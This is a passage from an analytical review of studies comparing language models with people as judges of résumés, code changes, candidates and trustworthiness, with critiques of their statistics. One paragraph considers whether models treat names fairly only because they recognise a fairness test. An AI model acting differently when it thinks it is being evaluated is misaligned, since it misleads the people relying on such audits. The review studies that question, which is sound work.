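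Both findings can hold because the two tests changed different things. Keita and colleagues varied much more than names. In their example, the same person applies as Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and as Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), a "technical" professional and "technical lead". An employer could reasonably consider some of those words relevant to pay, so the researchers tested the cues separately in a further experiment on 300 résumés and four models. Replacing only the feminine descriptions with masculine ones raised the salary in all four models, both when they acted as an ordinary recruiter and when they acted as a senior expert. Changing only the name, title and pronouns to a man's raised it significantly in three models as an ordinary recruiter, by 1.2% to 1.5%, and in only one as a senior expert.

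The two groups also asked different questions. Roy and colleagues asked models to judge how well an applicant fitted a particular job. A model asked to estimate a salary may partly be predicting what employers pay, and men are often paid more, so it could give a man a higher figure than a woman even if it rated them equally good. It would be harmful for an employer to base an offer on that figure, but the figure wouldn't show that the model rated the woman's abilities lower.

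Sample size may matter too. Keita and colleagues compared matched versions of thousands of résumés, so they could detect very small gaps. Roy and colleagues compared groups of 40 American names on each résumé, and would probably have missed effects that small. The studies also tested different models, mostly older ones in the salary study.

A model may recommend different jobs to two versions of a candidate for reasons unrelated to the names. GPT-4o-mini recommended noticeably different jobs to the male and female versions of the same candidate. In a small check on eight résumés, however, its recommendations varied about as much when the prompt stayed the same. The lists for the male and female versions overlapped by 0.527 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two lists from an identical prompt overlapped by 0.517.

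Names alone seem to have little effect on newer models' judgements of suitability. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In rankings of four, being listed first improved a candidate's position by an average of 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of ethnicity they measured.

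A model might treat names fairly only because it recognises the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equal every time and, when asked the purpose of the request, usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. But they also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties may have reflected the identical qualifications. The more informative version hid the comparison by using applications of varying quality, with each group's names appearing equally often at each level. Only 2% of the models' open-ended answers identified this version as a fairness test, and the rankings still showed no significant difference between groups. The hiring data ruled out a penalty for Black candidates of more than about 0.05 places in the ranking, but the data for loans and emergency care were not precise enough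 to rule out a larger one.

Applicants' names can affect employers' decisions, so employers are not a neutral standard. Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. That difference in contact rates can't be compared directly with a difference in scores or rankings. A fair comparison would give employers and models the same applications and names, and use real decisions rather than survey answers.

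### A model's preference for its own writing

Applicants now use language models to write résumés, and employers use the models to read them. This matters if models favour text they wrote, a tendency called self-preference. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* reports a test with 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. The researchers removed each résumé's opening summary and had a model write a new one from the rest. To limit differences in length, they kept the new summaries within the middle half of the range for the human ones. The model then saw its own summary and the person's, in random order, and chose the stronger. It saw no other part of the résumé and no job description.

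Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries. After the researchers adjusted for quality, the rates for the five larger models ranged from 67% to 82%. These rates are differences between two probabilities, so GPT-4o's 82% means that it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. (The study's published abstract gives a range of 68% to 92%, so the figures changed between versions.)

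The adjustment is crucial because the models may have written better summaries. The researchers first used a regression to compare the two summaries on length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. These measures account for some differences in quality, but they don't capture whether a summary highlights the applicant's best achievement. The human summaries were also uneven, and the shortest had only three words. The researchers also ran a version of the experiment in which the models only polished the human summaries. The preference was generally weaker but persisted, which makes it less likely that the models' summaries were preferred only because the models chose better facts.

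For the second check, 18 online workers judged pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. Each of the three models tested still tended to choose its own summary when the workers preferred the one written by a person. This is better evidence that the models were not just choosing the summaries people consider better. But only three workers judged each type of comparison, on 30 pairs apiece, and experienced recruiters might have disagreed with them.

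The models may like AI-written prose in general, as neither check shows that they preferred their *own* writing. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, both before and after the regression adjustment. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two rival models, by 12 and 15.5 percentage points after adjustment, but it favoured them over human-written summaries by much more. With the workers' choices as the standard of quality, no model significantly favoured itself over another, though the estimates were very imprecise.

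Authorship is harder to test than a name because researchers can't change who wrote a text while leaving its style alone. They can instead have other judges assess the same texts. *FiRE* (2026), which tests judges of machine translation, compares how often a model favours output from its own family with how often other models and people favour that output. If everyone likes GPT-4o's summaries, GPT-4o's preference for them need not be bias towards its own writing. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) raises the same possibility that models prefer their own answers to users' questions because those answers are better.

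To estimate the effect on applicants, the researchers simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, five candidates entered twice, once with a summary they had written and once with one written by the screening model, and the model chose four of the ten entries. The AI-assisted versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. Each candidate's two entries contained the same facts, but the simulation did not control for writing quality, so the advantage may combine self-preference with better writing. The simulation also assumed that half of the applications used the employer's model. If nearly everyone used it, AI-assisted applicants would compete against fewer human-written applications.

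The researchers tried two remedies. One was to tell the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text and consider only the quality of the content. The other was to take a majority vote among the original model and two much smaller ones that had shown little self-preference.

| | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for own summary | 82% | 79% | 72% |
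| With the instruction | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| With two small models voting | 30% | 23% | 29% |
| With two coin tosses voting (calculated) | about 41% | about 40% | about 36% |

The instruction adds almost no expense, but it worked well for only one model. The vote is less impressive than it looks, because replacing the two small models with coin tosses would also halve the large model's preference, without any improvement in judgement. The two tosses would agree half the time and settle the vote, leaving the large model to decide only the other half. The small models reduced the bias somewhat more than that. An employer would also need to know how often the panel chose the better summary, because random votes reduce a screening system's bias by making it less able to tell better candidates from worse ones.

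## Code review

A maintainer who reviews the volunteer's date fix looks for problems in it, may compare it with another way of fixing the bug, and decides whether to merge it into the project. A model could do one of these tasks well and another badly. It might spot that the fix fails on 29 February but still think it good enough to merge, or refuse a bad change for a reason the maintainer would find absurd. A single figure for agreement in code review would hide such differences. Researchers usually study one of these tasks at a time, most often criticising a change. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 of the 31 data sets from the era of large language models test some part of that task, such as writing review comments.

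### Noticing problems

Earlier researchers often scored a model's review comments by how closely the wording resembled a human reviewer's. But two people can describe the same bug in different words, so Crupi, Tufano and Bavota compared the comments by hand in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026). They collected 739 comments that reviewers had left on 240 pull requests from active Java and Python projects, then discarded those that asked for no improvement, such as "thanks!", which left 447 comments on 179 pull requests. They then gave ChatGPT, running the now old GPT-4 Turbo, each file that a reviewer had commented on, along with its changes, and asked for a list of issues.

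ChatGPT made 1,290 comments, nearly three times as many as the reviewers, but they covered only 45 (10%) of the reviewers' 447 points. The figure rises to 23% with partial matches, in which ChatGPT found the same kind of problem in the same place but was vague about it or suggested a different fix. ChatGPT did about equally badly on all the main types of comment, from bugs to documentation.

The 10% is hard to interpret without a human baseline, because a second maintainer reviewing the same changes independently would also have missed some of the first one's points and raised others. The reviewers' own comments are the list of points to find, so the reviewers automatically score 100%. Khan and colleagues recommend comparing models with several reference reviews, which would also show how much the human reviewers' comments overlap.

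ChatGPT missed some problems even when asked about them directly. Crupi and colleagues picked three kinds of comment that it had never matched: requests to rename a function, improve an error message or correct the condition in an "if" statement. When they asked it about each issue, for example whether the function names were appropriate, ChatGPT answered "ok" every time. A difference over names may be a matter of taste, but the faulty conditions were bugs, so ChatGPT was wrong about those.

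ChatGPT's remaining 1,189 comments matched nothing in the human reviews. To find out whether they were noise, the researchers read a sample of 292 and felt able to assess 269. They judged 43% of these meaningful, 25% not meaningful and 32% generic. The generic comments mostly asked the developer to double-check the change or consider further ones. If the whole sample of 292 is typical, ChatGPT made about 470 worthwhile comments that no reviewer had made, slightly more than the reviewers' own 447.

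At least one of ChatGPT's comments identified a real defect that the human reviewers didn't point out. A change to Certbot, a program that manages security certificates for websites, was supposed to shorten two lists of domain names, one for successful renewals and one for failures, if they grew too long. By mistake, the code replaced the list of renewals with the shortened list of failures. In another project, though, ChatGPT complained that two new log messages would duplicate each other, when they were in opposite branches of an "if" statement and could never both appear.

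The 470 "meaningful" comments were those that the researchers thought deserved the developers' consideration, so the number shouldn't be read as a count of defects that people missed. One of the comments, for example, suggested recording more detail in a warning. The researchers were not developers of these projects, and they knew that ChatGPT had written the comments. A reviewer may also have noticed the same issue and decided that it wasn't worth mentioning. Maintainers could give a better estimate if they judged a mixture of human and model comments without knowing which was which.

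Developers need time to check even a model's useful comments, and for each meaningful comment they would have to read more than one that was generic or mistaken. Crupi and colleagues therefore expect a model to make reviews slower, though perhaps better. They also cite an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code. Those who started from an AI-written review concentrated on the lines it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. A model that finds different problems from a human reviewer is therefore most useful if the reviewer reads the code before seeing the model's comments.

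### Choosing between versions

Developers who program with AI often choose between two pieces of code. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make the same choices, using a method they call TRACE. They took about 500 real choices from each of three settings. In the first, an extension to a code editor offered two ways to complete the code the user was writing. In the second, users chose between two edits they had asked for, and in the third, between two chatbot answers containing code.

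Thirteen judges compared the same pairs: seven general-purpose models, four models trained specifically to judge, and two small reward models, which score each option separately. The general-purpose and specialised models judged every pair in both orders. The table shows how often each of six judges made the same choice as the user, as a percentage. "Consistent" accuracy excludes pairs on which the judge's choice changed with the order, and "plain" accuracy includes them.

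| Judge | Completions: consistent | Completions: plain | Edits: consistent | Edits: plain | Chat: consistent | Chat: plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 38.8 | 64.5 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5 | 62.7 | 54.2 | 53.4 | 40.8 | 62.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 62.2 | 51.4 | 53.8 | 41.6 | 65.6 | 57.6 |
| Skywork Critic (trained to judge) | 63.3 | 48.6 | 56.1 | 32.0 | 61.9 | 51.6 |
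| Atla Selene 1 (trained to judge) | 62.0 | 46.0 | 54.4 | 30.4 | 67.4 | 24.4 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B (reward model) | 60.8 | 60.8 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 53.4 | 53.4 |

The best consistent accuracy was 68.1% for completions, 56.1% for edits and 67.4% for chat. Guessing would achieve 50%. A different judge did best on each task. Scores on other tests of judging poorly predicted these results. For example, Skywork Critic scored 93.3% on RewardBench but did little better than chance on edits.

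Many of the plain accuracies are far below 50%, which makes sense only if a judge is marked wrong whenever its answer changes with the order of the options. If so, random guessing would score 25%, because the judge would have to be right in both orders. Atla Selene 1 scored about 25% in chat. Its consistent accuracy of 67.4% was the highest, but it covers only the roughly 36% of pairs for which the model gave the same answer in both orders.

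Consistent accuracy overstates a judge's performance because it drops the pairs the judge found hardest, while plain accuracy understates it. A fairer measure counts each reversal as half right, which gives the judge's average accuracy if it saw each pair once in a random order. On this measure, the best results are about 65% for completions, 54% for edits and 64% for chat.

Human annotators judged 30 pairs from each setting, and their majority matched the user on 83% of completions (95% confidence interval roughly 66–93%), 67% of edits (49–81%) and 70% of chat answers (52–83%). With so few pairs, there is reasonable evidence that people did better than the best judge only for completions. Even that comparison favours people, because it sets a majority of several annotators against a single model.

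The instructions may also have lowered the models' scores. Mittal and colleagues wanted to measure how well models predict developers' preferences, but they told the models to judge relevance, accuracy and style impartially and not to let length influence them. A user in a hurry might sensibly pick the shorter answer, while a model following those instructions might well pick the other one.

To find where the preferences differed, the researchers fitted the same kind of regression to the users' choices and to each judge's. Eight criteria had significantly different weights across the three settings. For completions, the judges gave too much weight to whether the code's logic fitted the task and too little to whether the code was explicit and clear. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they favoured longer explanations, while users preferred shorter ones with more detail specific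 to their problem.

In one pair of completions, the task was to count, for each day, how many days in a row a share price had been no higher than on that day. One completion handled every day in a single loop. The other set the first day's result separately and started the loop at the second day, which made the code longer but the starting point explicit. Five of the eight judges that were consistent on this pair chose the single loop, but the user chose the longer version.

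These weights depend on another model, GPT-5.1, which decided which option in each pair was clearer, more robust and so on. Its scores had a correlation of 0.91 between repeated runs, but it may still judge clarity differently from developers. Inconsistency among the users could also make the judges seem to overvalue some criteria. It wouldn't explain why the judges gave clarity *less* weight than users did, so that finding is more convincing.

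Agreement looks much higher in *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning* (2026). Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues showed two models 146 pairs of Java code from before and after a refactor, and asked which version was clearer and easier to maintain. ChatGPT 5-mini agreed with the human reviewers on 91.8% of the pairs and LLaMA 4 Scout on 82.9%.

However, two reviewers had approved the refactor in every pair in the sample, so the "human" choice was always the new version, which was also always second in the pair. A program that always answered "second" would have scored 100%. Because the reviewers' verdicts never varied, Cohen's kappa between either model and the reviewers is exactly 0, and the sample can't show whether the models can tell a good refactor from a bad one. Amorim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73, but it measures agreement between the two models, and the counts they publish give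 only about 0.09.

At least one model disagreed with the developer in 33 pairs, meaning it failed to prefer the new version. This happened in 24 of the 84 pairs where the developer had moved a block of code into its own function, but in only 9 of the 62 where the developer had renamed a variable. Moving code may affect other parts of the program, whereas a reader can assess a new name from a few lines. ChatGPT warned that one new function might lose some of the program's behaviour, but the function only gathered repeated checks into one place. The researchers attribute 13 of the disagreements to missing context and another 10 to misreadings like this one.

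### Deciding whether to merge

A change can have no obvious problems and be better than the alternatives, yet still not belong in the project. METR's study of 296 AI-written pull requests, described earlier, gives the most detailed evidence here about how maintainers decide whether a change belongs. It compared maintainers' decisions with the results of automated tests, so it shows how far a reviewer who relied on tests would differ from the maintainers. It can't show whether a model would have made the same decisions as the maintainers, because the models in the study wrote the code but didn't review it.

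The code came from five models released between 2024 and September 2025. On average, about 58% of all attempts passed the tests, but the maintainers would have merged only about 23%, a gap of 35 percentage points. Both averages are calculated from the gaps that METR reports, and they count attempts that failed the tests as rejected by the maintainers.

Some of this gap reflects the maintainers' own strictness or inconsistency. METR corrected for this by dividing the maintainers' acceptance rate by 0.68, the share of the 47 already merged human changes that they accepted. This raises the rate from 23% to 33% and shrinks the gap to 24 points.

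METR's standard error for the 24-point gap is 2.7 points, but that doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68%. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. The correction also assumes that the maintainers would reject good AI-written changes as often as they rejected good human ones. They might not, because the human changes were finished versions that had already been through review, while the AI-written ones were first attempts.

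Maintainers refused some changes that they thought were nearly ready to merge. On average, they rated the human-written changes as 90% of the way to being ready, and they gave about 85% of them a rating of at least 80%, but they accepted only 68%. Many refusals must therefore have been over small matters. A model that disagreed with a maintainer's verdict on one of these changes might still rate it almost the same, so a good comparison should record how close each change was to being ready as well as the verdict.

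The maintainers also gave a main reason for each refusal. Some changes didn't fix the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some were badly written, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its test-passing changes didn't work properly. More of Claude Opus 4's failures were only about code quality, which is mainly where Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Claude models. Better tests would catch the changes that didn't work, but not the working changes that maintainers refused because they were badly written.

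METR also estimated that the tests' pass rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but the result depends heavily on which models and projects are included.

| Changes included | Gap between tests and maintainers, in points (standard error) | Growth of the gap, in points a year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
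| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, but its growth is less certain. The overall figure for growth is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the estimate for scikit-learn suggests the gap is shrinking. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and all of them are now more than a year old.

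The same pull requests would make a good test of a model as a reviewer, but its raw rate of agreement with the maintainers would be misleading. Maintainers accepted only about 39% of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, so a program that rejected all of them would agree with the maintainers about 61% of the time. A model that accepted all 47 human-written changes would match all of the projects' original decisions, but only 68% of those made by the maintainers in the study. Researchers would therefore have to decide in advance which set of decisions they wanted the model to match.

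### What separates high agreement from low

Some of the closest agreement between models and people is on whether code breaks an explicit rule. In *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built whole programs from written specifications, and a model checked whether each program broke any of the rules, such as a ban on certain libraries. The model agreed with the majority of human experts on 85.2% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.71. These figures imply chance agreement of about 49%, so the verdicts must have been split fairly evenly between violations and passes. Unlike the models in the refactoring study, this one could not have done well by giving the same answer every time.

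Models have done badly at judging whether code works, which is a question with a definite answer rather than a matter of taste. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues asked eight models, all now old, whether Java and Python functions did what their descriptions required, and compared the answers with test results. The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had a kappa of only 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. In Java it accepted 72% of the functions that passed their tests, but also 50% of those that failed.

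The difference may be in how much work each check takes. A reviewer can find a forbidden library by looking for its name in the code, but to tell whether a function is correct, the reviewer has to work out what it will do with every kind of input.

The researchers took 332 functions that GPT-4 Turbo had correctly accepted, introduced a bug into each, and asked it to judge them again. It rejected at least 88% of the faulty versions. But when they rewrote the original functions without changing their behavior, for instance by renaming a variable or swapping two independent lines, it rejected 21% of the Java versions and 36% of the Python ones. It may therefore have rejected some of the faulty versions because the code looked slightly unusual, rather than because it found the bug.

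GPT-4 Turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which passed their tests, compared with 28% of all the passing Java functions. Crupi and colleagues suggest that this is because human code looks less natural to a model than AI-written code. Another possible explanation is that the human functions covered every task in the set, while the AI-written functions that passed probably came from the easier tasks.

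GPT-4 Turbo did better at rating code summaries, a task with no answer key. Nine people and five of the models rated the summaries on three qualities, and He and colleagues later re-examined the same summaries. The table shows agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, between GPT-4 Turbo and the median human rating, and among the people.

| Quality | GPT-4 Turbo and people: Java | People: Java | GPT-4 Turbo and people: Python | People: Python |
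|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers what the code does | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Has no unnecessary information | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Easy to read and understand | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

People did better than the model in every row, even though the model had the easier target. The model came closest to people on coverage, where people also agreed most with one another. TRACE has the same pattern. Both the annotators and the best judges matched the users most often on completions and least often on edits, although this is weak evidence because there were only 30 human cases in each setting. The amount of code to compare doesn't explain why edits had the fewest matches, because the two options typically differed by 9 lines for edits, compared with 5 for completions and 123 for chat.

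Some questions may be easier for both people and models because the evidence needed to answer them is in the text. For example, a reader can check whether a summary mentions what the function returns. But whether the summary is easy to understand depends on who will read it, and whether an edit is the one the user wanted depends on what she plans to do next. Readability is a partial exception to this pattern. Lu and colleagues report a strong correlation between the model's readability scores and the average human score, although the newer models that He and colleagues tested had alphas below 0.2 on the readability of Java code. The two results are compatible because differences in leniency lower alpha but don't affect a correlation. Whole programs by different AI agents may also vary more in readability than short pieces of Java.

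ChatGPT's review comments matched the reviewers' less often when Crupi and colleagues gave it more information, even though missing information may cause much of the disagreement. For 155 of the pull requests, they gave it the title, the description, all the changed files and as many of the files those relied on as would fit. Its matches with the reviewers fell from 10% to 4%. It approved 56% of the pull requests without any comment, up from 4%, although reviewers had found something to improve in every one.

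This counts against the idea that GPT-4 Turbo failed only because it was given too little code. It may have handled very long prompts poorly, in which case newer models could make better use of the same files. But the files contain only part of what a maintainer knows. She may remember that the project tried the same approach two years ago and removed it, or know that the project is about to drop the feature the change fixes.

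## Hiring and other judgements of people

Like a maintainer, a recruiter knows things that are not in the file, such as how much training a new employee will get. In *Signal or Noise?*, Varshney and Ganuthula (2025) tested whether recruiters and models change their scores when they learn about the company. Three models (versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini) and three experienced recruiters scored résumés from 0 to 100 for a job as an associate product manager in Gurgaon, India. They saw the full job description alone, the same description with a profile of a multinational or a start-up, or only a bare outline of the job. The ten résumés were all different in some conditions and identical in others. The table shows each model's average score.

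| Résumés and context | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies: job description only | 69.4 | 50.5 | 72.8 |
| Ten copies: multinational | 66.5 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Ten copies: start-up | 73.3 | 77.8 | 73.6 |
| Ten different: job description only | 66.6 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Ten different: multinational | 67.5 | 58.5 | 73.5 |
| Ten different: start-up | 61.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 |
| Ten different: bare outline | 65.6 | 82.9 | 72.0 |

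GPT's scores changed most with the context, but not always in the same direction. The multinational's profile raised GPT's average score by about 26 points for the copied résumé and lowered it by about 6 for the different résumés. Both changes could be sensible if the copied résumé suited a multinational unusually well. They could also be ordinary variation between conversations, because each model scored all ten résumés in one answer and the total of 420 scores implies only one run per condition. The reported test statistics imply that a model's scores for ten identical copies had a standard deviation of roughly 10 points.

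The recruiters mostly gave lower scores. Their averages for the copied résumé were 42.5, 60.0 and 62.5 with only the job description, and 43.0, 68.5 and 45.0 with the bare outline, while GPT's average rose to 82.9 with the outline. Varshney and Ganuthula think missing information inflated GPT's score, but a candidate can also fail fewer requirements when the job description lists fewer.

Their averages don't fully support their conclusion that the experts gave lower scores than the models in every condition. GPT scored the copied résumé lower than two of the recruiters did, and one recruiter gave higher scores than Claude with the bare outline. The differences among the six judges were statistically significant in every condition, but that doesn't show that models differ from people, since the recruiters themselves were up to 25 points apart. One recruiter also gave every candidate zero in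 some of the later conditions.

The judges also gave different accounts of their criteria. When the prompt included only the job description, GPT's stated weights were 30% for work experience and 20% each for education and internships. For the multinational, its stated weight for leadership and soft skills rose from 15% to 25%. One recruiter gave experience 50% for the multinational and 75% for the start-up, because a start-up has no standard training and needs somebody who can take responsibility. Another gave 45% to experience, 35% to skills and 10% to education throughout, and the third used no fixed weights. If GPT's verdicts followed its stated weights, it would favour a recent graduate with good internships more than these recruiters would. But differences in average scores don't show whether the recruiters and the models would have shortlisted different people.

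### Choosing between two candidates

Having judges choose between two candidates, rather than score each one, removes differences in how generously they score. In *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference*, Slaykovskiy, Zvegintsev and colleagues (2025) used such choices to compare four tools that search for potential recruits. They ran 48 searches, including one for customer success managers in healthcare technology, and paired people whom different tools had returned at the same rank. OpenAI's o3-mini and eight American recruiters hired through a freelancing site picked the better match in samples of these pairs.

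Recruiters who agreed more often with the majority of recruiters also agreed more often with o3-mini, with a correlation of 0.82. Slaykovskiy and colleagues treat this as strong support for using the model as a judge. But an employer can't tell from a correlation across recruiters how often the model and the recruiters chose the same candidate.

Suppose a recruiter picks the majority's candidate in a share *a* of the pairs and the model does so in a share *m*. If their departures from the majority are unrelated, then:

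recruiter's agreement with the model = a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m) = (1 − m) + (2m − 1) × a

A recruiter's rate of agreement with the model rises linearly with *a* whenever *m* is above one half. If *m* is 0.6, a recruiter who matches the majority on 53% of pairs agrees with the model on 50.6%, and one who matches it on 74% agrees with the model on 54.8%. Over enough pairs, the correlation between the two rates would be perfect, yet the model would be little better than chance at predicting which candidate either recruiter would choose.

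With only about 50 pairs per recruiter, random variation would usually hide such a weak relationship, so o3-mini probably matched the majority more than 60% of the time. Eight recruiters are too few to tell how much more, since the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.27 to 0.97.

The recruiters' majority vote was also an unreliable standard. Individual recruiters matched it on 53% to 74% of pairs, or 66% on average. The majority apparently included each recruiter's own vote. If so, eight people voting by coin toss would match their own majority about 64% of the time, counting a four–four split as half a match. The recruiters may have disagreed because many pairs were close, or because a short search query leaves a lot unspecified.

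o3-mini and the recruiters ranked the four tools in the same order. This is better evidence for using o3-mini to compare tools than to pick candidates, because averaging over hundreds of pairs can produce a sound ranking even when the individual choices are unreliable. The top-ranked tool was Pearch.ai, and the researchers disclose that they work for the company that makes it. They took the searches from Pearch.ai's users and restricted some of them to people in the United States, where most of Pearch.ai's profiles were.

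Another company with a product to sell compared models with employers' actual decisions. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) used about 10,000 candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. They counted candidates as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a job. Nine general-purpose models, now old, read the job description and a résumé without the candidate's name. The models scored a random successful candidate higher than a random unsuccessful one 74% to 77% of the time.

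Match Score, a product of the researchers' employer, Eightfold.ai, reached 85%. Its developers had trained it on hiring data, which gave it an advantage at predicting employers' choices, whether or not those choices were good. The two candidates in a random pair might also have applied for different jobs, which could make this test easier or harder than choosing between applicants for one vacancy, depending on the jobs. Still, the test measures agreement with decisions that had consequences, and it covers far more cases than a panel of eight could judge.

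### Models that reject nobody

*You Are Rejected!* (Fu and Shi, 2025) asked nine models to act as hiring experts at a large Chinese technology company. Each model read nine sets of answers to a 216-question personality test for software engineers. It could strongly recommend each candidate, recommend them with reservations, or not recommend them. None of the 81 verdicts was a rejection, and GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended everyone.

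Ranking measures would miss this leniency. If a model strongly recommended the best two of nine candidates and recommended the other seven with reservations, its ranking would contain no mistakes, but a company that interviewed everyone it recommended would interview all nine. The MiniMax-M3 model that Roy and colleagues tested was similarly lenient. A rank correlation cannot be calculated for the two GPT models that gave everyone the same verdict.

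It isn't clear that people would have been stricter, because no human hiring managers judged the same answers. Eight of the nine candidates were language models that the researchers had told to present themselves as ideal employees, and a human manager might have liked them too. The ninth was a set of reference answers meant to reflect what the company wanted, yet seven of the nine models expressed reservations about it. GPT-5-chat didn't strongly recommend everyone. When two human volunteers took the test, it and a second model recommended both volunteers with reservations.

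*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) compares a model's leniency in rating people with the well-documented leniency of managers. On a five-point scale, managers rarely give employees the two lowest ratings and put most of them in the middle or just above it. Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies (among the largest listed American firms), a set of invented job applications, and a group of online workers.

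GPT-5-mini rated about 60% of the chief executives as having "met expectations" and almost never gave the lowest rating. That could be fair, since most of them may well have met expectations. But even when its instructions reserved the lowest rating for the worst fifth, it gave that rating to only 0.2% and the next lowest to 3.4%. Rating five executives at a time raised the share given the lowest rating to 0.8%.

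The model did better with the job applications, which GPT-5-mini had also written, at five levels of quality. It still rated weak applications too generously on an ordinary scale. Rating five applications at a time reduced its average error from about 0.75 to 0.51 of a point. When it was also told to give each rating to a fifth of the applications, the shares came out close to that target. Comparing candidates therefore helped here, but for the chief executives it spread the ratings out and also raised the average.

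Only the online workers had human ratings for comparison, from an earlier experiment. Each worker copied text from 100 hard-to-read images, arranged in ten pages of ten. The rater saw the result for one random page and estimated the percentage the worker got right overall. The average worker got 42.5%, so a sensible rater who sees 3 out of 10 should guess somewhat more than 30%, in case that page was unusually hard. The fitted ratings were:

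people's rating = 18.3 + 0.573 × percentage right on the page + 9.7 if the rating set the worker's bonus

GPT-5-mini's rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage right on the page

For a worker who got 3 out of 10, people gave an average rating of 35.5 without a bonus and 45.2 with one, while GPT-5-mini gave 36.0 either way. Without a bonus, people's average rating was close to the model's, but individual people's ratings often were not. The page result and the bonus together explained only 27% of the variation in people's ratings, while the page result alone explained over 99% of the variation in the model's.

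When it had no clear standard, GPT-5-mini was lenient and favoured the middle of the scale, as people were, but it did not share their generosity when a worker's pay was at stake. It was also more accurate than people, by about 9 points without a bonus and 13 with one, after an adjustment for how misleading the page was. The task suited a model because the correct answer was a percentage and the instructions supplied the average. Most managers have no such definite standard, so the results for the chief executives may better indicate how the model would behave in an ordinary appraisal.

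### Lending, babysitting and other acts of trust

Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, compared how far 1,000 online participants and five models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-5, trusted people described to them. The participants and models rated a senior manager, or decided how much to lend a business owner, how much to donate to the founder of a nonprofit, how many days to travel with a guide, or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The descriptions presented each person as high or low in competence, benevolence (wishing others well) and integrity, and varied the person's age, sex and religion.

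The table shows how strongly trust correlated with each quality. For the models, it gives the range across all five.

| Decision | Competence: models | Competence: people | Benevolence: models | Benevolence: people | Integrity: models | Integrity: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0.45 to 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.62 to 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Loan | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.25 to 0.59 | 0.11 |
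| Donation | 0.19 to 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.04 to 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Guide | 0.40 to 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 to 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Babysitter | 0.60 to 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.51 to 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.66 to 0.86 | 0.43 |

Both people and models generally rewarded all three qualities. Lerman and Dover conclude that the models did so more systematically. The correlations support this for loans, donations and babysitters, but for managers and guides, the correlations for people are within the models' range or above it.

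The comparison is also uneven, as Lerman and Dover acknowledge. Each model answered the same questions many times, whereas the human answers came from about 200 different people per decision. Some people would lend generously to almost anybody and others very little, so the correlation across the group could be low even if each person consistently rewarded honesty. This would matter most for decisions about money, where the human correlations were lowest.

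People who rated someone highly on competence, integrity or benevolence tended to rate them highly on the other two, which psychologists call the halo effect. The models' ratings of the three qualities were less closely related. Lerman calls people "messy and holistic" and AI "cleaner, more systematic" in Hebrew University's statement about the study, *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026). When competence and integrity were held fixed, most of the models lent less to benevolent applicants.

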